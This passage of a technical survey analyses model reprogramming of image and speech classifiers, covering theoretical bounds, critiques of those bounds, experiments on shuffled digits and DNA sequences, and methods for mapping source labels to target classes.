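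They show that the network must at some point classify all its training inputs correctly. As training continues, the loss approaches zero and the weights grow without limit, but their directions settle down. In the limit, each neuron with a positive second-layer weight either points in the direction of a vector v₊ or makes no contribution relative to the others. Neurons with negative second-layer weights do the same with a vector v₋. Here v₊ is the shortest vector whose dot product with every positive training input is at least 1, and v₋ is its counterpart for the negative class. However many neurons the network has, its answer is then the sign of

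ReLU(v₊ · x) − ReLU(v₋ · x)

In the example, v₊ is (1/3, 1/3) and v₋ is (−1/2, −1/2), so both dot products depend only on the sum x₁ + x₂. A program adds a separate constant inside each ReLU, so the network's output still depends only on that sum. No program can therefore make the network distinguish inputs with x₁ > x₂ from those with x₁ < x₂ when the sum is the same.

A program also cannot reverse the network's answers. When the sum rises, the first ReLU's output rises or stays the same and the second's falls or stays the same, so their difference never falls, whatever the two constants are. The two-neuron network from the earlier section could detect either x = 1 or x = −1 because both of its neurons raised the output and the program could turn off either one. In the trained network, turning off either neuron leaves one that still moves the output in the original direction.

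### Proposition 4

Englert and Lazić's Proposition 4 turns this into a limit on accuracy. The target task is a Bernoulli task with template φ, where each of the d pixels matches the correct template with probability 1/2 + τ. The output mapping m is either 1, which keeps the network's two answers as they are, or −1, which swaps them. Let α be the angle between v₊ − v₋ and φ. If m cos α is negative, then for every program p the accuracy is at most

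1/2 + 1/2 · exp(−2dτ² cos² α)

The condition means that the target task's direction, under the label mapping, is opposed to the one the network has learned. For a fixed angle, if the difficulty 1/τ grows more slowly than √d, the second term goes to zero as d grows and the best possible accuracy approaches 50 per cent.

To prove this, take m = 1 and suppose first that v₊ · p is no greater than v₋ · p. The network outputs "positive" only if v₊ · (x + p) exceeds v₋ · (x + p), which requires (v₊ − v₋) · x to be positive. But this product is negative for nearly all inputs of the positive target class, because φ points away from v₊ − v₋, so the network misclassifies them. If v₊ · p is greater than v₋ · p, the same argument shows that the network misclassifies nearly all the negative inputs. The user's choice of p therefore determines only which class the network mostly misclassifies.

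For instance, let d be 10,000 and τ be 0.05. If cos α is −0.3, no program can exceed 50.6 per cent accuracy. The limit rises to 80 per cent if cos α is −0.1, and to 99.8 per cent if it is −0.01. A random template typically has a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude, so Proposition 4 alone barely limits accuracy on most unrelated target tasks. The network would still do badly on them, because it responds only to v₊ · x and v₋ · x, and a template at such an angle shifts each of these by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even the best rule based on both numbers would be right only about 55 per cent of the time.

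Swapping the labels removes the limit for a particular task, since it makes m cos α positive. Englert and Lazić argue that no mapping chosen in advance works for every task, because each one fails for the templates on one side. If the template closely matches v₊ − v₋, the correct mapping lets the network perform the target task without any program, so reprogramming in the full sense is impossible. Englert and Lazić prove a similar limit for two Gaussian classes.

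Real image classifiers are far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires images of different classes to have a dot product of zero or less. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel could be above 0 in two photographs of different classes. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks and two source classes, and it describes the limit of infinite training. Englert and Lazić suggest that longer training might defend against reprogramming, but they didn't test this. The ImageNet networks of 2018 had been trained to high accuracy and were still easy to reprogram for MNIST.

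### The neural tangent kernel analysis

Chung and colleagues relate the quality of the source model to reprogramming more directly in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*. Their tool is the *neural tangent kernel*, which for a network f with adjustable numbers θ assigns to each pair of inputs the value

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′)

If this dot product is large, a training step that changes the output for x also changes the output for x′. In very wide networks, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so a formula can predict the result of training.

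The kernel values for all pairs of training inputs form a matrix. Its eigenvalues, together called its *spectrum*, measure how easily training can fit different combinations of labels. The smallest one, λ, belongs to the combination that is hardest to fit. Chung and colleagues assume that training minimises the squared error with a regularisation constant σ, and they prove that the remaining training error is at most σ/(σ + λ) times the error of a network that always outputs zero. With λ = 9σ, for example, this factor is 0.1. (The proof omits a square. The correct factor is the square of this one, which makes the upper bound true but loose, while a lower bound in the same theorem can fail.)

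In reprogramming, the adjustable numbers belong to the input transformation and the output mapping, and the kernel is the sum of one part from each. The source model affects both parts. Chung and colleagues describe it by a kernel of its own, with smallest eigenvalue λ_S, and they assume that it responds to the transformed target inputs about as strongly as to its own training data. For the part that comes from the input transformation, they then derive a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the form

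constant × λ_S/(λ_S + σ) × λ_A

A larger λ_S also lowers the error bound on the source task, which is how they explain the observation that better source models are easier to reprogram.

The last factor, λ_A, causes a problem. It is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how the input transformation moves each pair of target inputs when its adjustable numbers change. A program moves all target inputs in exactly the same way, so this matrix has the same entries for every pair. For two inputs and a program of one pixel, it is

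(1, 1; 1, 1)

which has the eigenvalues 2 and 0. λ_A is therefore zero for any additive program with two or more training inputs, and the lower bound is zero however good the source model is. The bound for the output mapping has a similar problem, since it contains a factor that becomes zero as soon as two source images have the same label. The smallest eigenvalue of the reprogrammed model can still be positive, as it is for the two-neuron network, but these bounds don't connect it to the source model.

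That leaves the experiments as the main evidence. Chung and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks, VGG networks and ResNets of several depths on ten ImageNet classes, then reprogrammed them for CIFAR-10 and the house numbers in SVHN. λ_S rose with depth, so the theory predicted a lower loss for deeper source models. A frame of 1,344 adjustable numbers enlarged the target images from 24 by 24 pixels to 32 by 32. With this frame, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so these runs are weak evidence about successful reprogramming.

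A second version, which worked much better, replaced the frame with a fully connected layer that computes every pixel of the new picture from all the pixels of the target image. Between the shallowest and the third depth, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 38 to 45 per cent for the plain networks and from 44 to 47 per cent for the VGG networks. For the ResNets it fell from 48 to 47 per cent, and their target loss rose from 1.49 to 1.54, although λ_S predicted that the loss would fall. Such a layer is more powerful than a program because it has millions of weights and changes each target image differently.

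The last experiments put a frozen CLIP model in front of a convolutional network, with published results for one to four layers. As layers were added, accuracy on the source task rose from 52 to 65 per cent, but the reprogrammed model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved only slightly. It rose from 48.5 to 51.5 per cent with the fully connected layer, while with the frame it rose from 46.6 to 50.1 per cent and then fell to 48.0.

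### Does a complex source model help?

Based on their fourteen tasks, Zheng and colleagues conjectured that a source model is easier to reprogram if it has learned a complex function than if it has learned a simple one. They had no measure of complexity, so it is difficult to say what would count as evidence against the conjecture.

Englert and Lazić's trained network supports the second half. Its neurons point in only two directions, so it computes a very simple function and gives a program almost no different responses to use. But their random networks were never trained, and most still reached around 90 per cent on MNIST, so a source model doesn't seem to need to have learned anything. In a two-layer network, 100 random neurons point in 100 different directions, and the program can switch off those that don't suit the target task. Perhaps a source model needs a large variety of responses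 to its input, which can come from either training on a varied task or random weights.

This version would also explain why Zheng and colleagues' AlexNet failed on MNIST after training on Chinese digits, if that training had left its neurons responding to only a few features. Nobody has checked this. One could test it by training the same architecture on the same ImageNet photographs, varying the complexity of the task by grouping the labels into 10, 100 or 1,000 classes, and then reprogramming each version. Variety alone probably isn't enough for harder target tasks, where the learned features may also be useful in themselves, as the DNA results suggest.

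A network's size and depth are poor proxies for its complexity. Among Elsayed and colleagues' trained ResNets, the 101-layer network did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, ahead of the 152-layer one. Across all six trained networks, ImageNet accuracy correlates with reprogramming accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.76, but this mostly reflects the difference between the Inception networks and the ResNets. Among the three Inception networks, Inception V3 had the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the highest reprogramming accuracy on CIFAR-10.

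The way a network was trained can also make little difference. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed a version of Inception V3 that was given *adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples to the training data to make a network more robust. It classified 97.52 per cent of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared to 97.53 per cent for the ordinary version. They point out that adversarial training protects against small changes to familiar images, while a program can be large and the target images are of a different kind.

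Architecture makes a clear difference even among untrained networks. Englert and Lazić found that, on all three target tasks, EfficientNet-B0 was generally the easiest of their random networks to reprogram and ResNet V2 152 the hardest, but they don't know why. Depth may be part of the reason, but ResNet V2 101 did slightly better on MNIST than ResNet V2 50, which has half as many layers, when both used the blend that worked well for most networks.

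## Whether the old task has to resemble the new one

A program can make a network trained on ImageNet photographs classify digits. How surprising this is depends on which of three kinds of resemblance between the tasks we mean. The target inputs may look like the source inputs. The source model may already sort the target inputs into the desired classes without a program. Or the model's internal response to the target inputs, with the program applied, may be close to its response to the source data. Reprogramming can succeed without the first two. It is harder to say whether it needs the third, because the main theorem about internal responses has a flaw.

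### Digits with shuffled pixels

Digits and photographs both contain edges and curves, so a network might simply apply to digits what it learned from photographs. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by putting the pixels of the MNIST digits in a random order, which turns each digit into a speckled square without any strokes. They then reprogrammed the six ImageNet networks to classify these squares. The table compares the accuracies on test images, in per cent:

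| Source model | Ordinary digits | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Inception V4 | 96.5 | 97.2 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

Four of the six networks did better on the shuffled digits, and the average accuracy rose from 96.4 to 97.0 per cent. The pixels must have been shuffled the same way in every image, because a new order for each one would have preserved only the amount of ink, which isn't enough to tell ten digits apart this reliably.

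The target inputs therefore don't have to look like photographs. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that transferring knowledge between the two kinds of data doesn't explain reprogramming. Their conclusion holds for knowledge about shapes, but the network still has the filters it learned from photographs, which respond to any arrangement of light and dark pixels. The experiment doesn't rule out that these filters help with the new task.

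MNIST is also an easy test, because individual pixels already reveal a lot about the digit. A linear classifier trained directly on the pixels does equally well with or without shuffling, since rearranging its weights in the same way gives the same scores. Shuffling CIFAR-10 would have been a harder test, but Elsayed and colleagues shuffled only MNIST.

### Text and DNA as pictures

The target inputs in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* were text and DNA sequences rather than images. Neekhara and colleagues learned a small square of pixels for each token, which was a word in the text tasks and a single base in the DNA tasks. To classify a sequence, the user lays its tokens' squares side by side in a 384 by 384 pixel image. Ten ImageNet labels stand for each target class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit among its labels.

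One of the DNA tasks was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Each sequence had 60 bases, and each base took up a square 48 pixels wide, so a sequence filled most of an 8-by-8 grid. DNA has only four bases, so the picture consisted almost entirely of four repeated tiles. The other DNA task was to recognise 500-base sequences that wrap around a protein called histone H3.

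Neekhara and colleagues compared the reprogrammed networks with classifiers trained directly on each task. A further experiment tested how much the learned squares could do without any image network. It replaced the network with a linear layer that received the average of a sequence's squares. These are the accuracies in per cent, with EfficientNet-B4 as the reprogrammed network:

| Target task | Reprogrammed network | Best classifier trained directly | Squares and linear layer only |
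|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, sentiment | 93.5 | 95.9 | 89.9 |
| IMDB film reviews, sentiment | 87.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| AG news, topic | 90.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia articles, topic | 96.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Splice junctions | 92.0 | 93.3 | 50.4 |
| Histone H3 | 80.2 | 86.8 | 75.1 |

The squares and the linear layer did better than the reprogrammed network on three of the four text tasks, so high accuracy on these tasks is weak evidence that an image network can process language. The DNA tasks are more informative because averaging the squares discards the order of the bases, and without that order the linear layer did very badly on splice junctions.

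Training networks on photographs improved their accuracy when they were reprogrammed to classify DNA sequences, although the two kinds of data have nothing visible in common. On splice junctions, ResNet-50 reached 48.6 per cent with random weights and 94.5 per cent with trained ones, and EfficientNet-B4 rose from 50.2 to 92.0. Some of this difference may come from the normalisation problem that Englert and Lazić found in untrained networks. Training made less difference to Inception V3, which reached 91.2 per cent with random weights and 95.1 with trained ones.

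The vision transformer was the best reprogrammed network on splice junctions. It scored 95.3 per cent, higher than any of the classifiers that Neekhara and colleagues had trained on the DNA itself. On histone H3, it scored 82.6 per cent, about four points below the best of those classifiers.

Neekhara and colleagues also limited the mosaic to a tenth of the pixel range and added it to an ordinary photograph. The vision transformer still scored 95.1 per cent on splice junctions, so it made almost no difference on that task whether the input looked like a photograph. Its accuracy on histone H3 fell to 76.6 per cent, perhaps because the fainter mosaic was harder to detect.

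### Accuracy before there is a program

A source model might be easier to reprogram if it already puts most target inputs in the desired classes. Zheng and colleagues measured this with *domain alignment*, the accuracy on target images padded with zeros, with no program added. In their first-order formula, domain alignment corresponds to the starting loss L(0), which should be low if alignment is high.

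Across the study's fourteen tasks, domain alignment ranged from 2.5 to 14.3 per cent. The two lowest values were for the ImageNet networks on Chinese digits, 2.5 per cent for AlexNet and 5.3 per cent for EfficientNet. With a program, these same two tasks had the highest accuracies in the study, 97.2 and 98.1 per cent. The two networks that had learned Chinese digits each started at 9.9 per cent on MNIST, and a program raised them only to about 20 per cent.

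Domain alignment stayed near 10 per cent because the networks put most padded images in one or a few classes. They did this because an MNIST digit covers less than 2 per cent of a 224-by-224 input, and the padding that fills the rest is the same for every digit.

Low domain alignment can also come from the label mapping. Suppose a network perfectly separates the ten digits, assigning every 0 to "goldfish", every 1 to "tench", and so on, but the mapping pairs each digit with a different label. Its domain alignment would be 0, although another mapping would give 100 per cent without any program. Domain alignment therefore measures agreement with one particular mapping and is a poor guide to whether the network's features suit the target task.

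Zheng and colleagues conclude that the alignment of the source and target domains doesn't affect reprogramming accuracy in practice. Their results establish that reprogramming doesn't require the domains to be aligned beforehand. But all fourteen alignment values were below 15 per cent, so the results don't show how high alignment would affect accuracy. If a network already classified 90 per cent of the target inputs correctly, the user could get that accuracy without the program.

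Similarity between the old and new tasks isn't enough to make reprogramming work well. Reprogrammed ImageNet networks classified Chinese digits far more accurately than reprogrammed MNIST networks did, even though MNIST also consists of digits. The ImageNet networks' more varied training may explain the difference, but any benefit from task similarity was too small to offset it.

### Reprogramming speech models for time series

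In *Voice2Series*, Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021) studied similarity after the program has been added. Their source models recognised 35 spoken words, such as "yes" and "up", with about 97 per cent accuracy. The target tasks were to classify *time series*, sequences of measurements such as heartbeats, engine-sensor readings or the movements of worms. A program of about 16,000 numbers filled the positions that the time series left empty in a one-second recording.

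The output mapping randomly assigned as many words as possible to each target class, using no word twice. In a task with two classes, each class had 17 words, and its probability was the average of those words' probabilities.

Yang and colleagues tried this on 30 datasets, some with only about 20 training examples. The better of their two source models matched or beat the best published accuracy on 19 of them. Its average accuracy was 89.4 per cent, compared to 88.0 for the best published results and 57.6 for fine-tuning the same model. The fine-tuning result probably understates what that method can do, since on one seven-class dataset it scored 9.5 per cent, less than random guessing would achieve if the classes were equally common.

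They also report that models trained on spoken commands worked better as source models than models with the same architecture trained on other sounds. They think this may be because a spoken command is about as short as the time series. But the model trained on commands also had the lowest error on its source task, so its accuracy could explain the difference just as well.

### The Voice2Series bound

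The paper's theorem limits the error on the target task using two quantities, the error on the source task and a distance between two sets of logits. The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. For two distributions μ and μ′ and any p ≥ 1, it is

W_p(μ, μ′) = (inf_π ∫ ‖x − x′‖^p dπ(x, x′))^(1/p)

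where π ranges over all ways of pairing points from μ with points from μ′, and inf means that the cheapest pairing counts. For p = 1, it is simply the average distance the points have to move. If one distribution consists of the points 0 and 4 and the other of 1 and 5, the cheapest pairing moves 0 to 1 and 4 to 5, so W₁ is 1.

Error here means the *risk*, the average Euclidean distance between the model's list of probabilities and the correct list, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect answer to √2, or about 1.41, for a completely confident wrong answer.

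Let z_S(x) be the source model's logits for an input x, K the number of source classes, ε_S the source risk and δ* the program that minimises the target risk. The theorem is

target risk ≤ ε_S + 2√K · W₁(μ(z_S(x_t + δ*)), μ(z_S(x_s)))

where μ denotes the distribution of the logits, x_t is a target input and x_s a source input. If the reprogrammed target inputs produce the same distribution of logits as the source data, the distance is zero. According to the theorem, the target risk is then no greater than the source risk. Chen concludes that reprogramming should improve with a more accurate source model and with better-aligned logits.

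### How the distance changed during training

Yang and colleagues tracked the distance while learning a program for a six-class dataset from bone-ageing research. The distance fell along with the test loss, which they take as a sign that the program gradually moves the target logits towards the source logits.

The fall in distance fits the theorem, but it would probably also happen if the theorem were irrelevant. Before training, the network often assigns padded inputs to one or a few classes, while the source data spread over all the classes. Learning the target task separates the inputs and raises the logits of the correct classes, and both changes make the logits more like those of the source data. The fall in distance could therefore be a result of successful training rather than its cause.

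Yang and colleagues also used the distance to compare their two source models. Over the 30 datasets, the more accurate model had a smaller average distance, 1.829 against 1.873, and a slightly lower source loss, 0.1709 against 0.1734. Its average accuracy was 89.4 per cent, against 87.4 for the other. They expected this order from the theorem, but a quantity unrelated to accuracy would put two models in the right order half the time.

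The bound is far too loose to explain any of these accuracies. With 35 source classes, 2√K is about 11.8, so a distance of 1.829 gives an upper limit of about 22 on a risk that can never exceed 1.41. The distance would have to be below about 0.1 for the bound to be informative here.

To save computing time, Yang and colleagues also substituted the *sliced Wasserstein distance* for W₁. They projected the logits onto 1,000 random lines and combined the distances along these lines. The result can be much smaller than W₁. For two clouds of points in 35 dimensions that differ only by a shift, it is about a sixth of W₁.

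### A flaw in the theorem

The theorem compares the logits regardless of which labels they belong to. Suppose the source model recognises cats and dogs almost perfectly and uses only the centre of the picture, so a frame can't influence it. Let the target task use the same photographs with the two labels swapped. The source risk is close to zero, and the distance is zero because the logits have the same distribution in both tasks. But the model gets almost every target label wrong, so the target risk is close to 1.41.

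Swapping the labels in the output mapping would solve this task. If every photograph had a random label instead, no mapping would help. The distance would still be zero, but the target risk would be about 0.7.

The mistake is in the lemma behind the theorem. According to the lemma, if one input is drawn independently from each domain, the average difference between the model's outputs is at most 2√K · W₁. This bound is zero when the two domains are identical, but two independent draws may still be a cat and a dog, for which the outputs are very different.

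One can repair the bound by comparing the logits class by class. Moving an input's logits by some distance changes its loss by at most that distance, because the softmax function never increases distances. If each class is equally common in both tasks, it follows that

target risk ≤ source risk + average of W₁ within each class

where common classes count for more in the average. This version doesn't need the factor 2√K. It requires the reprogrammed 3s to produce logits like those of the tiger sharks, if "tiger shark" stands for 3, and no longer accepts a mere match between all the digits and all the photographs. Yang and colleagues didn't measure these distances separately for each class.

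### Why a large distance doesn't predict failure

Even a correct upper bound of this kind can show only that reprogramming works, not that it fails. If the risk is at most 0.2, reprogramming must work well, but a bound of 22 allows any risk from 0 to 1.41.

The distance can be large even when the network makes no mistakes. Suppose a model with ten classes gives the correct class a logit of 10 and all the others 0 on each source input. With the program, it gives the correct class a logit of 30 and all the others 0 on each target input. The logits have to move by 20, so even the repaired bound is useless, but the network classifies every target input correctly and more confidently than it classified the source inputs.

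In the usual ImageNet set-up, only ten of the 1,000 classes represent digits, so a perfect program would send every digit to one of those ten. About 99 per cent of the source photographs belong to the other 990 classes. The logits for the digits and the source photographs would therefore also have very different distributions, unless the comparison left out the photographs from those 990 classes.

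The results on shuffled digits and DNA are consistent with the idea behind Voice2Series. Shuffling changes the input before the program is added, and domain alignment describes the predictions at that stage. The Voice2Series distance describes the logits after the program is added. A mosaic of DNA bases may look nothing like a picture of a goldfish and still produce similar logits. Neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues measured this distance, so it isn't known whether it was small in their successful runs.

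### Distant tasks in more recent work

The theory in *Model Reprogramming Demystified* (2025) considers how strongly the source model's output responds to small changes in the transformed target inputs, rather than the distance between source and target data. Its Theorem 2 gives an upper limit, as well as the lower limit described earlier, on the eigenvalues of the part of the kernel that comes from the input transformation. The upper limit depends on the strongest such response among the target inputs.

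The upper limit implies that reprogramming can get stuck when the target inputs are too unlike anything the network can process. If the output didn't respond to changes in any of the transformed inputs, all these eigenvalues would be zero, and gradient descent couldn't improve the program. This happened in the two-neuron network when a strongly negative program switched off both neurons. The theorem doesn't otherwise restrict what the inputs look like, but it doesn't guarantee success on distant tasks either, because its lower limit is always zero for an additive program.

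Researchers still choose target tasks far from the source data. Ye and colleagues' 2026 study of learnability cites a 2025 paper in which Vinod, Chen and Das reprogram language models to represent protein sequences. Proteins, like sentences, are sequences of discrete symbols, so the two tasks have similar formats even though their contents are unrelated.

Resemblance may still affect how much the program adds once the output mapping is fitted. In the comparison by Li, Ansari and colleagues described earlier, training the program after fitting the mapping helped on house numbers, which have no corresponding ImageNet classes, but not on CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles also appear in ImageNet. These are only two datasets, and they differ in more than their resemblance to ImageNet.

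## How outputs are relabelled and where information is lost

If the source model separates the target classes but the output mapping pairs its labels with the wrong target classes, a better mapping solves the problem. But if the model gives the same output for inputs from different classes, no mapping can separate them. In their 2026 study of learnability, Ye and colleagues show that the approximation error is exactly the sum of a loss from the mapping and a loss of information in the source model's output.

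### One source label for each class

The simplest output mapping is arbitrary. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, paired the digits with the first ten ImageNet labels. The program then has to make the model give each class of images a label that may be unrelated to it.

A *frequency-based* mapping assigns each target class the source label that the model predicts most often for its images. To find these labels, the user pads the target images with zeros, runs them through the model without a program, and counts the top predictions for each class. Once a label is assigned to a class, no other class can use it.

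Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, found that such a mapping becomes outdated as the program changes. They reprogrammed a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to classify photographs of 102 kinds of flowers from the Flowers102 dataset. When they repeated the count with the trained program in place, the most frequent label had changed for several flowers, to labels such as "cardoon", "daisy" or "paper towel", so training had pushed the program towards labels that were no longer the best choice.

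Their remedy, *iterative remapping*, repeats the count with the current program and chooses the labels again before each pass through the training data. It then trains the program for one pass with the new mapping. The labels change often in the early passes and then settle.

Chen and colleagues compared the three mappings on 13 datasets. These are some of the accuracies for ResNet-18, in per cent:

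| Target dataset | Classes | Arbitrary | Frequency-based | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 102 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 12.9 | 18.1 | 24.8 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 43 | 46.1 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 9.3 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 10 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 65.5 |
| Average of all 13 | | 30.8 | 40.0 | 43.4 |

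Counting frequencies helped most on Oxford Pets, where ImageNet has labels for many of the same breeds. It made almost no difference on house numbers, where the program could evidently steer the ten classes towards arbitrary labels. The program mostly failed to do this with 102 kinds of flowers.

Chen and colleagues point out that iterative remapping brought the largest gains on datasets with many classes. With ResNet-50 as the source model, however, it did slightly worse than frequency-based mapping on three of the 13 datasets.

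The labels it selects often make visual sense. It paired marigolds with "orange" and spear thistles with "cardoon", which have similar colours and shapes. Chen and colleagues think this resemblance helps to explain why reprogramming works, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an arbitrary mapping did nearly as well on house numbers.

With CLIP, the wording of the class descriptions matters, and Chen and colleagues chose it with the same iterative method. They combined each class name with 81 templates, such as "a close-up photo of a …", and treated every combination as a possible source label. This raised accuracy from 70.0 to 83.7 per cent on Flowers102 and from 56.8 to 63.9 per cent on a set of textures, compared with a program trained for one fixed template. The gain was less than 1.5 points on eight of the other nine datasets.

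### Several source labels for one class

A network often spreads one target class over several source labels. *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 dog for which an ImageNet network produces high logits for both "Chihuahua" and "basenji". A one-to-one mapping discards one of these labels. It can also leave a class without its best label. In another example from the paper, the best label for cars is "moving van", but the mapping has already given that label to lorries.

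The obvious remedy is to assign a group of source labels to each class, as Yang and colleagues and Neekhara and colleagues did. The rule for combining the scores in a group can change the predicted class. If the two labels for class A have probabilities of 0.4 and 0, and the two for class B have 0.3 and 0.2, averaging selects B but taking the highest value selects A.

The Bayesian-guided mapping gives every source label a weight for every target class. The user runs the training images through the source model with the current program and counts N(s, t), the number of images from target class t for which the model predicts source label s. If N(s) is the total number of images with that prediction, the weight is proportional to

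N(s, t) / (N(s) + λ)

where λ is a small constant. The weights for each target class are then scaled to add up to 1. To classify an image, the user multiplies each source logit by its weight for class t and adds up the results, which gives a score for that class. Like iterative remapping, the method recalculates the weights as the program changes. The mapping itself needs no gradients.

Without λ, the fraction estimates the probability that an image belongs to class t given that the model predicts s. The frequency-based mapping uses the probability that the model predicts s given that the image belongs to class t. Even if the model often predicts s for images in class t, s is a poor sign of t if the model also predicts it for many images from other classes.

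Cai and colleagues introduce λ to avoid dividing by zero, but it also reduces the influence of rare predictions. With λ = 1, a label the model predicted once keeps half its weight before scaling, while one it predicted 50 times keeps 98 per cent.

For example, take 100 dogs and 100 cats, three source labels and λ = 0:

| Source label | Dogs with this prediction | Cats with this prediction | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "cat" |
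|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua | 50 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Basenji | 40 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Tabby cat | 10 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

A frequency-based one-to-one mapping would pair dogs with "Chihuahua" and cats with "tabby cat". Suppose a new photograph of a dog has logits of 2 for "Chihuahua", 8 for "basenji" and 3 for "tabby cat". This mapping compares only the 2 and the 3, so it predicts "cat". With the Bayesian weights, "dog" scores about 4.6 and "cat" about 3.9, so the prediction is correct.

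A second version of the method takes the K most probable source labels for each image, instead of only the top one, and adds their probabilities to the totals, so a close second choice also counts. Cai and colleagues tested both versions on twelve datasets with ResNet and ResNeXt networks and report that both versions outperformed existing label mappings.

### A linear layer on the outputs

The user can also train the weights by gradient descent, along with the program. A linear layer that turns 1,000 logits into scores for ten classes has 10,000 weights, plus a constant for each class. It is more flexible than the Bayesian mapping because its weights can be negative, so a high logit for one label can lower a class's score.

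Cai and colleagues warn that this layer becomes large when there are many target classes. For SUN397, a scene dataset with 397 classes, it would have 397,000 weights, about eight times the number of parameters in Chen and colleagues' program.

A linear layer on the logits may also account for most of the accuracy by itself. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 logits as linear functions of 512 internal features, so the logits normally determine the features, and a linear layer on the logits can compute anything that a linear probe on the features can. A linear probe adapts a model without any program. Chen and colleagues' linear probe on ResNet-18 reached 85.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 86.2 per cent that Li, Ansari and colleagues got with an untrained program and a fitted output mapping.

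### The two parts of the approximation error

Ye and colleagues consider a source model that returns only its predicted label. They compare three error rates:

- R* is the lowest error that any classifier could have on the target task.
- R_all(g) is the lowest error possible with the input transformation g if the output mapping may assign any target class to each source label.
- R_H(g) is the lowest error possible with g and a mapping from H, the set of mappings that the user allows.

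The approximation error is then

min over g of { [R_all(g) − R*] + [R_H(g) − R_all(g)] }

(strictly an infimum, since there may be no single best g). Neither bracket can be negative. The first is the *information loss*, which occurs when inputs with different correct answers receive the same source label, because any mapping must then give them the same answer. The second is the *mapping restriction*, which is how much worse the result is when the best relabelling is not allowed.

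The formula holds exactly because R_all(g) cancels out, leaving R_H(g) − R*. The split is useful because the two losses need different remedies. Unlike the Voice2Series bound, the split doesn't depend on how closely the target data resemble the source data.

A task with four equally common inputs shows how this works. The correct answer is "yes" for A and B and "no" for C and D. The only mapping the user allows takes "tench" to mean yes and every other label to mean no. There are three possible programs:

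| Program | A (yes) | B (yes) | C (no) | D (no) | Information loss | Mapping restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tench | tench | tench | goldfish | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | tench | hammerhead | goldfish | goldfish | 0 | 25% |
| 3 | hammerhead | hammerhead | goldfish | goldfish | 0 | 50% |

Programs 1 and 2 both get one answer in four wrong. Program 1 gives C the same source label as A and B, so no mapping can give all three the correct answer. With program 2, the user can correct the mistake by mapping "hammerhead" to yes as well. Program 3 gets the most answers wrong under the original mapping but gets every answer right under the new one.

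The approximation error is 25 per cent with the original mapping and 0 if the user allows every mapping. Both losses depend on the same g, so the program that loses the least information may not be the best one for a restricted mapping.

Iterative remapping can get stuck in an example like this. If the search begins with program 1, the best mapping is the one already in use, since no input receives the label "hammerhead". With that mapping, neither of the other programs does better. Alternating between changing the program and changing the mapping therefore never brings the error below 25 per cent, although changing both at once could bring it to 0.

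The most information is lost when the model gives every target input the same label. With ten equally common classes, even the best mapping is then wrong 90 per cent of the time. Many of Zheng and colleagues' networks were close to this state before they had a program.

Ye and colleagues prove a similar formula for models that return logits, with a linear layer as the output mapping. For the same program, logits can't lose more information than the predicted label, because that label is the one with the highest logit. With program 1, C's "goldfish" logit might be almost as high as its "tench" logit, while the "goldfish" logits of A and B are much lower. The logits would then distinguish C from A and B even though all three get the same label.

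But a linear layer can't reproduce the rule "yes if the highest logit is for tench or hammerhead" for all possible logits. For example, if the layer gives those two labels equal positive weights and the logits are 5 for "tench", −5 for "hammerhead" and 1 for "goldfish", the first two cancel out even though "tench" has the highest logit.

### Rotated digits, odd or even

Ye and colleagues tested the split with six networks trained on upright MNIST digits. Three were *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers, and three were LeNets, which are small convolutional networks. The team froze all six and used only their predicted digits. The target task was to decide whether a digit rotated by 90 degrees was odd or even.

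The input transformation either left every image unchanged or rotated them all by the same angle, which could be 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The "program" was therefore only a choice of rotation, not a learned pattern of pixels. The output mapping was either any of the 1,024 ways to assign "odd" or "even" to the ten digits, or one of 20 threshold mappings. A threshold mapping gives one answer for digits below a cut-off and the other for the rest, or the same answer for every digit, so it can't express the alternation between odd and even.

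Ye and colleagues tried every combination of rotation and mapping on the training examples and kept the one with the fewest mistakes, so a failed search can't explain the results. These are the average errors on 4,000 held-out images, in per cent:

| Rotations allowed | Mappings allowed | MLP, 50 examples | MLP, 3,200 examples | LeNet, 3,200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Threshold | 47.01 | 43.85 | 39.60 |
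| None | All | 44.16 | 39.80 | 35.38 |
| Four | Threshold | 39.67 | 36.13 | 33.52 |
| Four | All | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

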